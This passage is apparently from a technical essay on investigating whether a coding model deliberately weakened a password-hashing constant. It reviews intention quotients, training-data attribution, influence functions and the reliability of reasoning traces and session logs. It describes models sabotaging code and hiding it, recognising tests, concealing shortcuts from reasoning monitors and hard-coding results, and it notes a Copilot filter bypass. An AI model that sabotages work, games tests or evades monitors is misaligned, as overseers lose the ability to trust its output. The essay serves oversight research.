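Adding a sentence to a prompt can change more than the feature that sentence describes. In another of Ward and colleagues' trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user had the knowledge. But GPT-4 may not have recognized the text as instructions for C-4 until the user named the explosive, or it may have recognized the text all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4.

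The threat version of the password request has the same weakness. "Criminals have already broken into the shop" raises the stakes, but it also brings up security, so the model might look up current advice it would otherwise have ignored. The reviewer can add a sentence about security to both versions and vary only the severity. If the count is then the same across the two versions, the topic caused the earlier change.

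A model may also notice that it is in a test. In the investor-email experiments, Kimi K2.5 wrote that the scenario might be a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved nearly the same way in those runs as in the others. Aditya and Gerson distinguish between noticing that a setting is artificial and working out what the test measures, because only the second lets a model adjust its behaviour to get a particular result. But a model might work out what the test measures without writing it down. The risk is greatest for sabotage, since a saboteur that recognizes the test has a strong reason to write 600,000. Reusing the original project with its real files, and changing as little as possible, makes the test harder to recognize. It also avoids some of the artificial features that *how to design environments for understanding model motives* warns can mislead an investigation.

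### The intention quotient

For agents in a fully modelled environment, such as a driving simulator, there is a way to measure how closely behaviour fits an aim. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start from an event that has happened, for example a car hitting a pedestrian. They calculate the probability of the event under the agent's own policy, and the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could have produced. The intention quotient in state s is

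ρ(s) = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

A value of 1 means that the agent did as much as possible to bring the event about, and 0 means that it did as much as possible to prevent it. The denominator is the scope of agency, which measures how much the agent's choices could matter. If a collision was almost unavoidable, the scope is close to zero and the quotient is poor evidence. For a whole sequence of states, the method averages the quotients and gives more weight to states with a larger scope:

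ρ(sequence) = Σ σ(s)ρ(s) / Σ σ(s)

where σ(s) is the scope in state s. The investigator sets an upper threshold for evidence of intention and a lower one for evidence against it. If the result lies between them, or the scope is too small, the method generates similar scenarios, such as one with a slower car or a pedestrian who is visible earlier, and averages over those as well.

For the password function, the quotient depends heavily on which policies count as reasonable. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of cracking a given password within a month at 600,000 iterations, 20% at 100,000 and 80% at 1,000. If all three counts are possible, a model that writes 100,000 has a quotient of (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.2, which looks like evidence against sabotage. But a saboteur who wants to avoid notice would never write 1,000. Without that option, the highest chance is 20% and the quotient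 is 1. Cano Córdoba and colleagues face the same choice when they exclude cars that drive unreasonably slowly from the comparison.

The quotient for one request depends only on how the count affects the passwords, so it would be the same for a saboteur and for a model that wrote 100,000 out of habit. The quotient can distinguish them in scenarios where habit and an intent to harm lead to different numbers. If the rest of the project uses 600,000, a model that follows the surrounding code writes 600,000 and its quotient falls to 0, while a saboteur who still writes 100,000 keeps a quotient of 1.

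## Tracing a value to the training data

If a model writes 100,000 iterations regardless of the request, it probably learned the number in training, and a reviewer may want to know where it came from. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed to an output. They range from simple text search to calculations that predict how the model would have differed without a particular document.

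### Searching for the text

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) found that code models do this less than models trained on ordinary text, and that larger models do it more.

The best-known case in code involves the constant 0x5F3759DF, which appears in a fast routine for estimating 1/√x in the video game Quake III Arena. The routine reads the bits of x as a whole number, halves that number, subtracts the result from the constant, and reads the bits of the answer as a fraction again. One more line refines the estimate. The programmer Armin Ronacher tested GitHub's assistant Copilot on this routine in 2021, according to *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025). *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that Copilot would still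 write the routine, including the constant, even with a filter on to block suggestions that match public code. A trivial change to the prompt, such as a different comment style, got past the filter because the output no longer matched word for word.

The constant is strong evidence of memory because it is so specific. It has 32 bits, so a random value would match it about once in 4.3 billion tries. The routine needs a constant in that region, but many neighbouring values work about as well, so the task explains only the first few digits.

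Searching a model's training data requires access to it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data in about 4.5 seconds. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. From each position in the answer, it finds the longest passage that also occurs in the data. It keeps the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten documents containing each one.

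The tool's rules suit prose better than constants. A match cannot continue past a full stop or a new line, so the dot in `hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac` or the decimal point in a learning rate of 0.01 can cut it short. The filter for distinctive passages favours long ones with rare tokens, and most conventional constants don't appear in such passages. A reviewer would do better to query the underlying index directly for the function's name and the number.

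Renamed variables also make a value harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with changed names. The tool did well on excerpts of seven tokens, but on excerpts of more than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks the match into shorter fragments, which occur in many documents. If a model writes `pwd` where its source had `password`, a search for the whole line may fail even though the iteration count came from that source.

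### The value of a match

Finding 0x5F3759DF in the training data all but settles its origin, although the search doesn't show which of the many copies of the routine mattered. A match for 100,000 next to `pbkdf2_hmac` is little help in explaining why the model used that count. Trillions of tokens almost certainly contain that combination, so the search would succeed whether the model followed convention or chose the count for a purpose, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents their tool finds as causes of the output.

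Counting how often each value appears in the training data is more useful than finding a single match. If 70% of the calls there pass 100,000 and 5% pass 600,000, convention is enough to explain why the model chose 100,000. These counts measure naturalness against the best possible reference, the code the model learned from.

A failed search can also help, because if no document has 87,000 in such a call, the model can't have copied the whole call. A calculation, a slip or a random draw then becomes more likely. The reviewer first has to search for other spellings of the number, and for code that stores it in a variable before passing it to the function.

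An exact match with faulty code doesn't prove that a model memorized it. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code that came before each faulty line in 546 past bugs from open-source Java projects. Of the bugs the models wrote, 44% were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o, 83% were. Memorization is a plausible explanation, since both the faulty and the corrected versions are public. But some mistakes are easy to make independently. In one example, GPT-3.5 and the original programmer both wrote `p1` where the code needed `p2`, a slip either could have made without seeing the other's code. Separating the two explanations requires a similar model that was not trained on the project's code.

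### A model that never saw the code

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared target models trained on a certain set of functions with reference models that had seen less of them or none. The reference models were mostly earlier saved versions of the target models. Both had to complete each function from its opening line and the code before it. An AI agent then ran the original and the two completions on about ten inputs. A function counted as functionally memorized if the target's completion gave the same results as the original on at least 80% of the inputs but had clearly different text, and the reference's completion failed the test.

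Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. In one case, the original contained hard-coded values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B's version had a completely different structure but used the same values, and its output matched the original's on 80% of the inputs, compared with none for the reference model's version.

A constant can therefore stay the same when everything around it changes. For OLMo-3-32B, comparing the text would have missed 92% of the functions that the execution test flagged.

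The researchers chose functions with distinctive logic, such as business rules, so the rates don't apply directly to routine code. Some of the target models' advantage may also come from greater skill, since they had trained on much more than the tested functions.

The memorized functions also rarely had a single source. The Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had an average of 83 counterparts in the training data with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for those it didn't reproduce.

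### From leaving one out to an influence score

Meeus and colleagues compared models trained with and without a whole batch of data. The equivalent for a single document is the leave-one-out question of how the output would change if the developers had trained the model on everything except that document. Answering it directly requires retraining the model in full once for each document. Influence functions estimate the answer from the trained model alone. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation below follows *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

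Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z. For a language model, the loss is the surprisal of the text. Training on n examples looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Now give one example z some extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

With ε = 0 this is the ordinary trained model. With ε = −1/n the example drops out completely, which is the case of interest. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

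(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

where the gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss for each parameter. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing z is a step of −1/n in ε, so it moves the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z). To find the effect on a query z′, the output under investigation, multiply this movement by the query's own gradient. Dropping the constant 1/n leaves the influence score:

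I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on the query. The model would then be less likely to produce that output, so z supported it.

The factor ∇L(z) measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss on the training example. It is close to zero if the model already predicts the example perfectly. The factor H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the parameters. Where the average loss curves steeply, the parameters move little because moving them would raise the loss on other examples. Where it is nearly flat, even a small gradient moves them a long way. The factor ∇L(z′)ᵀ measures how much the loss on the query depends on each parameter, and the transpose, ᵀ, makes the product a single number. A document about Roman history might change many parameters and still score near zero for the password line, because that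 line depends on different ones.

A model with one parameter shows the calculation at work. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 5, the model always predicts θ, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². The best prediction is the mean, 2. The gradient for the 5 is θ − z = −3, and H is 1. The estimated shift from removing the 5 is

(1/4) × 1 × (−3) = −0.75

The true shift is −1, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 1. The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all four examples, even though removing one example removes a quarter of it. In this model the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so with a million examples the error would be negligible.

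For a query of 5, the gradient is −3, so removing the 5 from training changes the query's loss by an estimated (−3) × (−0.75) = 2.25. For a query of 1, the gradient is 1 and the estimated change is −0.75. The positive change means that training on the 5 helped the model predict a 5, and the negative change means that it made the model worse at predicting a 1. The true changes are 3.5 and −0.5, so both estimates have the correct sign but are inaccurate in size.

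### A convention with thousands of sources

Measuring the effect of leaving out one training example is a poor way to find a convention. Suppose the training data include 10,000 password functions, of which 9,000 use 100,000 iterations and 1,000 use 600,000, and the model has learned to write 100,000 with a probability of 0.9. Leaving out one of the 9,000 would lower that probability by about 0.00001, to 8,999/9,999. Each of these functions has almost no influence by itself, even though the model would always write 600,000 if all 9,000 were left out.

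Adding up the individual estimates understates the effect of removing all 9,000 functions, because each estimate assumes that the other 8,999 are still there. The sum is 9,000 × 0.00001 = 0.09, which predicts a fall from 0.9 to 0.81, but the real fall is to zero.

A value with a single source is much easier to trace. If one function in 10,000 uses 87,000, the model gives that value a probability of 0.0001, or about 13 bits of surprisal. Without that function, the probability would be zero and the surprisal infinite. Removing one of the 9,000 functions that use 100,000 would raise the surprisal of 100,000 by only about 0.00002 bits.

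A ranking of training examples with one or two very high scores suggests a specific source. A convention should produce a flat ranking, but a flat ranking can also mean that the method found nothing relevant. Distinguishing these two cases requires removing the whole group of examples and retraining, or at least estimating the group's combined effect.

### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a network with 100 million parameters has 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store or invert, so practical methods replace it with something simpler. They often also compress each gradient into random combinations of its entries, which roughly preserve how similar two gradients are. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods.

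Gradient similarity, or GradSim, measures how closely the gradients of the training example and the query point in the same direction. It leaves out the curvature and needs the least computation of the three.

TrackStar replaces the Hessian with the product of each compressed gradient with itself, averaged over the training data and the queries. This gives less weight to directions in which nearly every gradient is large, since those directions do little to distinguish one example from another.

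K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time. A layer's gradient combines its input with an error signal passed back from later layers. K-FAC assumes these two are independent, so it can describe the layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for each. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries each replace one with a trillion. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects part of the approximation error but needs another pass through the training data.

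Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, in 2023. Grosse's team used EK-FAC on models of up to 50 billion parameters, according to *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025). Sindlinger and colleagues report that the team read the top-ranked examples and found that the scores depended more on surface features of the text than on its meaning.

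Model size has since become less of an obstacle. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*dattri-LLM*, 2026) ran several methods on models of 110 billion parameters with four graphics processors. However, each run scored only 512 training sequences, and a pretraining corpus has billions of documents. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (*Influcoder*, 2026) made scoring 35 times as fast by training a small network to imitate gradient-similarity rankings, but the network is significantly less accurate on kinds of data it was not trained on.

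Better approximations can't fix every error, because the derivation assumes training has reached a minimum, and developers usually stop before that. Other methods avoid this assumption by following an example's effect through the recorded training steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked these estimates against real reruns that left one example out of one step. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the estimates ranked the examples in exactly the same order as the reruns.

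| Model | Correlation with the usual formula | Correlation after matching the formula to the real optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

The usual formula assumes a simpler optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) than developers use today. Deng and colleagues also found that the estimates get worse when updates are larger and when more training follows the example. If that holds at full scale, a number the model learned early in a long pretraining run would be among the hardest to trace.

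### Retraining without the target data

A training example may get a high influence score because of an incidental similarity to the query. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore built cases in which they knew the right answer. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence they could find that had it. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, then kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The full model must have learned the property needed for those items from the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank these sentences highly.

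They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical. One was the use of "there are" with quantifiers, where "There are few cars" is correct and "There are all cars" is not. Another was agreement between a reflexive and its noun, as in "The boy hurt himself". The remaining two were word order in certain questions and the use of words like "anymore", which need a negation. The other properties were facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland.

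Filtering worked well for most of the grammar. With 5.6 billion tokens, for example, accuracy on words like "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Filtering worked much less well for facts. The full model had learned roughly 113 of the 601 facts that its data supported, and a new model trained without any sentence that mentioned both names still got more than half of those right. A model can guess a capital from other patterns in the data. Similarly, a model trained without any password function that contains 100,000 might still write that number in one, because it is round and common elsewhere.

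The ranking used a contrast score. For each test item there is a correct sentence s⁺ and an incorrect one s⁻ that differs from it only in the property, and the score of a training sentence z is

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

Subtracting removes most of what the two sentences have in common. A training sentence about boys getting hurt supports "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" about equally, so its contrast should be small. The table gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the target property, using the largest models and the best influence method in each case. It also gives results for BM25, a standard search formula that compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight.

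| Target | Share of the top ten | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with quantifiers | up to 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% | K-FAC | About equal |
| Words that need a negation | up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Reflexives | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

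GradSim was consistently the weakest method. In most settings, all the methods gave higher contrasts on average to sentences with the target property than to others, so the scores are informative. But most of the ten top-ranked documents would often lack the property.

Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, has no reflexive but links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten, and most of them fall into these two groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranks to a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text.

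These models are small by current standards, there was only one training run for each amount of data, and none of the tests involved code. The scoring used a sample of about five million sentences, so some influential sentences may be missing from the rankings.

### Comparing 100,000 with 600,000

The contrast score suggests a way to trace a constant. This is a proposal, which nobody seems to have tested. The investigator would take the password line and make a second copy that differs only in the count:

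ΔI(z) = I(z, line with 100,000) − I(z, line with 600,000)

Documents that taught the model how to call `pbkdf2_hmac` support both lines and should largely cancel out, leaving the support for one number over the other. If the loss covers only the tokens of the number, the score estimates how removing z would change the ratio of the two probabilities. A positive score then means that the odds would shift toward 600,000.

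If a model trained on the invented dataset has a single parameter, which sets the odds between the two counts, each of the 9,000 functions with 100,000 scores about 1.1 and each of the 1,000 with 600,000 scores −10. Each of the rarer functions has more influence because the model predicts it badly. The scores always add up to zero at a minimum of the training loss, so their total can't show which number the data favour. An investigator should instead look at what kinds of documents have positive scores. They might be old tutorials, copies of Python's documentation, or something less expected.

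Plain search could work nearly as well as influence scores. BM25 found the reflexives perfectly because the word that differed, such as "himself", identified the right sentences. It did badly on facts because the word that differed, such as "France", occurs in many irrelevant sentences. The number 100,000 also occurs in many irrelevant places, so influence scores might do better, but adding the function's name to the search would remove much of their advantage.

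Kou and colleagues describe splitting a training example's influence score among its tokens, which is possible because the example's gradient is a sum over those tokens. An investigator could use this to see whether a tutorial's support for 100,000 comes from the number itself or from the text around it.

Their own results suggest that the training data behind an output may not resemble it. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model, on a mixture of maths and programming examples and found that the maths examples raised the probability of correct programs, with difficult maths examples having more effect than easy ones. In a second model, which reasons at length before answering, the most influential tokens for code were those marking structure and syntax. A model's tendency to write a particular constant could therefore come partly from documents that don't contain it.

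### Attribution to a concept

For an investigator who suspects sabotage, training examples that could have made the model more likely to weaken code matter more than documents that contain the number 100,000. But if the query is the password line, influence functions will probably return other password code, because they tend to rank superficially similar text highly.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query with a concept. Each layer of a network represents its input as a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in this space that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Let f_v(x) measure how strongly an input x activates the direction v. The score becomes

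I_v(z) = ∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

and ranks training examples by their effect on the trait instead of on one particular sentence. In one comparison, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice about revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy along the way. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to themes such as legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence traced it to criminality and conspiracy theories.

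To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets that were half harmless and half bad, including one with insecure code. They then removed the top-ranked examples, trained again, and had another language model score the retrained models for "evil" from 0 to 100. The scores fell substantially in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top-ranked examples raised the scores. With insecure code, the score was near 1 for the full set and about ten times as high for the top-ranked examples.

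A shortcut that compares each example's activations directly with the trait's direction took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, while the full method took 1,170 seconds. The shortcut sometimes failed when the bad examples had little to do with the trait on the surface, as with mistakes in school maths. Weak constants could pose the same problem, since an iteration count has no obvious connection to a trait such as evil.

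To apply the method to a model suspected of sabotage, a developer would first need a direction that represents deliberately weakened work. Kowal and colleagues tested directions for evil and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A direction trained on insecure code might represent carelessness just as well as intent.

### When the scores guide a change

If influence scores identify causes, deleting the top-ranked examples should change the model's behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, looking at whether the models declined to answer questions that have no known answer. They took the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest scores, deleted them or counted them double, and trained again. The effects were weak, often no better than for random examples, and sometimes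 went in the wrong direction.

Rewriting the same examples worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept each question but replaced its answer with either a refusal or a non-refusal. This shifted the model's behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. The table gives OLMo2-7B's score on HarmBench, a safety test where higher is safer. The selected examples were those rated most helpful to refusal based on influence scores, so deleting them should have lowered the HarmBench score.

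| Change to the training data | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Deletion | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

These results seem to conflict with those of Kowal and colleagues, whose deletions worked, but the data may explain the difference. Half of each of their main datasets was bad by design, so a good ranking could remove a large part of the cause at once. Luo and colleagues removed a small part of an ordinary dataset, and the model could learn much the same thing from the remaining examples. Password functions are more like Luo and colleagues' case, since deleting a few hundred influential ones would leave thousands that contain the same count. A developer who wants the model to write 600,000 should probably correct the number in those examples rather than delete them.

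A training example may have contributed to a value even if removing it doesn't change the model's output. The model may still write 100,000 after a tutorial that contributed to that value is removed, because the other documents are enough to produce it.

Kou and colleagues used influence scores to change the mix of training data, replacing easy maths problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. Accuracy on a maths competition rose from 10% to 20%, which is three more problems out of 30, and accuracy on a programming benchmark rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. These gains could easily be partly luck, and they concern general skill, which is very different from the choice of a single number in a line of code.

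### Missing data and missing documents

Nearly all of this requires the training data, which the developers of the leading models don't publish. OLMoTrace could work for any model, as Liu and colleagues point out, but only if someone with the full data runs it. Influence functions also require the model's parameters. An outside reviewer can search public code instead, but a match shows only that the model could have learned the value, which was already clear for 100,000. The reviewer can also study an open model instead, though its data and behavior may differ from those of the model that wrote the line.

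Developers can compare saved versions of a model from before and after a stage of training, as Meeus and colleagues did. If the earlier version writes 600,000 and the later one writes 100,000, the change happened during that stage, and developers can narrow their search to its data and methods.

A value learned during reinforcement learning may not appear in any document used at that stage. For example, a grader that rewards fast test runs can push the model toward low iteration counts that none of the training tasks mention. The low counts then come from the scoring rule and the model's own attempts, which the developer may not have kept. A developer who records the attempts and their gradients during training could look for the ones that pushed the count down, which a text search of the task descriptions would miss.

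Knowing where a model learned a value doesn't establish why the model used it. If an investigator proves that a model learned 100,000 from an old page of Python's documentation, the number may still be a conventional default, a kept default or a saboteur's choice. All three would produce the same search result and nearly the same influence scores, so distinguishing them requires tests of purpose, such as changing the login budget. Attribution would be more informative if it traced the value to a source that habit doesn't explain, such as fine-tuning examples in which an assistant weakens code and hides this from the user.

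## Stated reasons and records of decisions

Models often give a reason for a constant, whether in a comment, a commit message (the note that accompanies a saved change), reasoning written before the code, or an answer to a later question. The reason can sound convincing even if it had no part in producing the value, so the reviewer needs to find out whether it did.

### Reasons before and after the value

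A model writes its text in order, so a written reason can influence only a number that comes after it. The two versions below differ in whether the reason comes before or after the number.

```python
ITERATIONS = 100_000  # keeps logins at about 100 ms

# Keep logins at about 100 ms
ITERATIONS = 100_000
```

When a model writes a number before the comment explaining it, it draws the number v from P(v | p), where p is everything written so far, and then the comment r from P(r | p, v). The comment may report something the model had already taken into account, or it may just be the text that usually follows that number. When the model writes the comment first, it draws the number from P(v | p, r), so the comment could have affected the number, but it did so only if other comments would have led to other numbers.

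A reviewer can test this if they can write the start of the model's answer, which is always possible with an open-weight model. They change "100 ms" to "one second" in the comment and let the model continue. At one microsecond per iteration, a model that calculates the count from the comment should write about 1,000,000. If it still writes 100,000, the stated budget didn't determine the count.

The order of lines in a finished file can differ from the order in which the model wrote them. A coding agent often edits a file several times, and it may have written the constant first and added the comment above it later. The session log records the order of these edits.

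A model nearly always writes the commit message after the code, usually with the change in its context. To see whether the message adds anything, the reviewer can show the model the same change in a fresh conversation and ask for a commit message. If the new message gives the same reason, the model could have worked out that reason from the code alone, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A detail that the code doesn't contain, such as "87 ms on the staging server", is more useful because the reviewer can look for the measurement.

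Asking the model later, in a new conversation, gives even weaker evidence, because the model has no memory of writing the line and reads it as any other programmer would. It may also be inclined to defend what it sees. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) cites findings that AI-written tests tend to capture what a program does instead of what it should do, and that a model that sees faulty code tends to write tests that assert the faulty behaviour as correct. The model's explanations may have the same bias, and a reviewer may accept a plausible one even if it is false.

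### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A model's reasoning trace, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can influence the value, but so can factors it never writes down. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models leaned towards (A) and defended it with arguments about the question, without mentioning the pattern. Those models reasoned step by step because the prompt asked them to, while developers now train models to reason, so the result is better evidence about earlier models than about current ones.

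*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, recommended reading traces for signs of intended misbehaviour. It warned that the method misses some cases and that developers' choices could make it less reliable.

A training run at Google shows how that can happen. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the grader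 could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. The run was small, and Google did not release any model from it.

After the change, a trace that didn't mention a shortcut was much weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one. If a model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take, the absence of a mention would have reduced the odds of a shortcut by a factor of about nine (1/0.112) at the start of the run, but less than three (1/0.364) by the end. For constants such as iteration counts, similar training could teach a model to keep writing low values that make tests run faster and to stop mentioning the tests.

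Models can also do more and more without writing down their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. The UK AI Security Institute, where they work, tested how hard a maths problem models could solve with no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The earlier models solved problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

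Most constants need far less thought than that. A person can compare 100,000 with 600,000 iterations in well under six minutes, so even the earlier models could probably have done it without writing anything down. A trace that never mentions 600,000 is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't consider it. Earlier models were more likely than current ones to leave a written trace of a more elaborate plan, such as working out which iteration count a particular attacker could only just manage to crack.

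The institute also told models to keep specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, the test used explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Some models may have had the ability before anyone measured it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any current model, but the benchmark that showed this did not exist when Google released the model.

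These findings weaken the evidence from a trace without a stated reason more than the evidence from a trace with one. In an invented example, a model that weighs two iteration counts writes the comparison down 60% of the time, and a model that follows convention writes a similar passage 5% of the time, because such passages are common in tutorials. Finding the comparison then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.05 = 12 in favour of a kept default over a conventional one. Not finding it gives 0.4/0.95, or about 0.4, which changes the odds much less. Neither ratio helps detect a saboteur, who could write an innocent comparison on purpose. Traces are still worth reading because, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), other methods cannot yet fully replace them.

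### Evidence from the session

A coding agent's session log contains the files it opened, the commands it ran and their output. The output comes from the computer, so it is harder for the agent to make up than a stated reason. For a value in the code, a reviewer can search the log for a specification that contains it, a calculation that produces it or a parameter sweep that led to it, and check that the source gives the same number.

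If a timing script measured 0.8 microseconds per iteration and the login budget is 100 milliseconds, the budget allows 125,000 iterations. A model that then wrote 100,000 may have left a margin or may not have used the measurement. If a sweep tried only 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000, it could not have selected 600,000, so the reviewer has to ask where those three candidates came from. If the model ran a timing test after writing 100,000, the test can't have produced the number, though it may be why the model kept it.

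Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, made a similar check on a large scale. They asked AI agents to reproduce the results tables of 48 social-science papers, using the original data and a description of the methods. The agents could not see the papers, their code or their results. In early trials, agents that had the results often copied them. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini therefore checked every script the agents wrote for hard-coded results, meaning numbers presented as statistical results but not computed from the data.

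The hard-coding audit rated 293 runs clean and 42 not clean. Some of the 42 may be false alarms or runs with missing files. Kohler and colleagues found that the same model flagged too many runs in a companion audit for access to forbidden files. Runs that were not clean averaged 2.55 out of 5, compared with 3.03 for clean ones. Hard-coding evidently didn't give those runs an advantage overall, but the comparison doesn't show how it affected any particular result.

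This audit works because a regression coefficient has to come from the data. A timeout or an iteration count usually doesn't, so a missing calculation isn't suspicious unless the code describes one. If a threshold has the comment "tuned on the validation set" and the complete log has no such run, the comment is false. The model may have copied both the comment and the number from public code, but the reviewer now knows that nobody tuned the threshold for this task.

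A constant can also be correct even if the agent recorded no reason for it. One of the papers in the experiment didn't explain how its data coded political parties. The agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, assumed that 100 stood for Democrats. Another agent, OpenCode, running GPT-5.4, correctly assumed 200. The scripts alone don't show whether OpenCode found support for 200 in the data or guessed, but its log might.

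### Reconstructing the choice afterwards

Finding out what a program does differently from its specification is easier than finding out why. Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 trace each failed result to a source, such as a mistake by the agent, missing data or a gap in the paper's description. When people checked a sample, they confirmed 49 of 53 differences as meaningful, but only 33 of the 49 explanations. People also found the explanations hard to judge. Two of them rated the same 27 cases and gave the same verdict on the source in only 13, largely because one of them chose "unsure" more often.

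The results also depended on which model traced the differences. Of the same 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agents and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6%. Both models had the paper, the original code and the agent's code. A reviewer who asks one model why another wrote the value 100,000 usually has less evidence.

Wu's tool AssumptionMiner has an easier task, which is to list a program's implicit assumptions, the choices that the prompt leaves open and the code settles. The tool gives a language model the prompt and the code, and asks for every such choice along with a realistic alternative to each. Wu tested it on the benchmark of 180 tasks and 676 assumptions, using a score called F1. If P is the share of the tool's findings that match the reference list, and R is the share of the reference list that the tool finds, then

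F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

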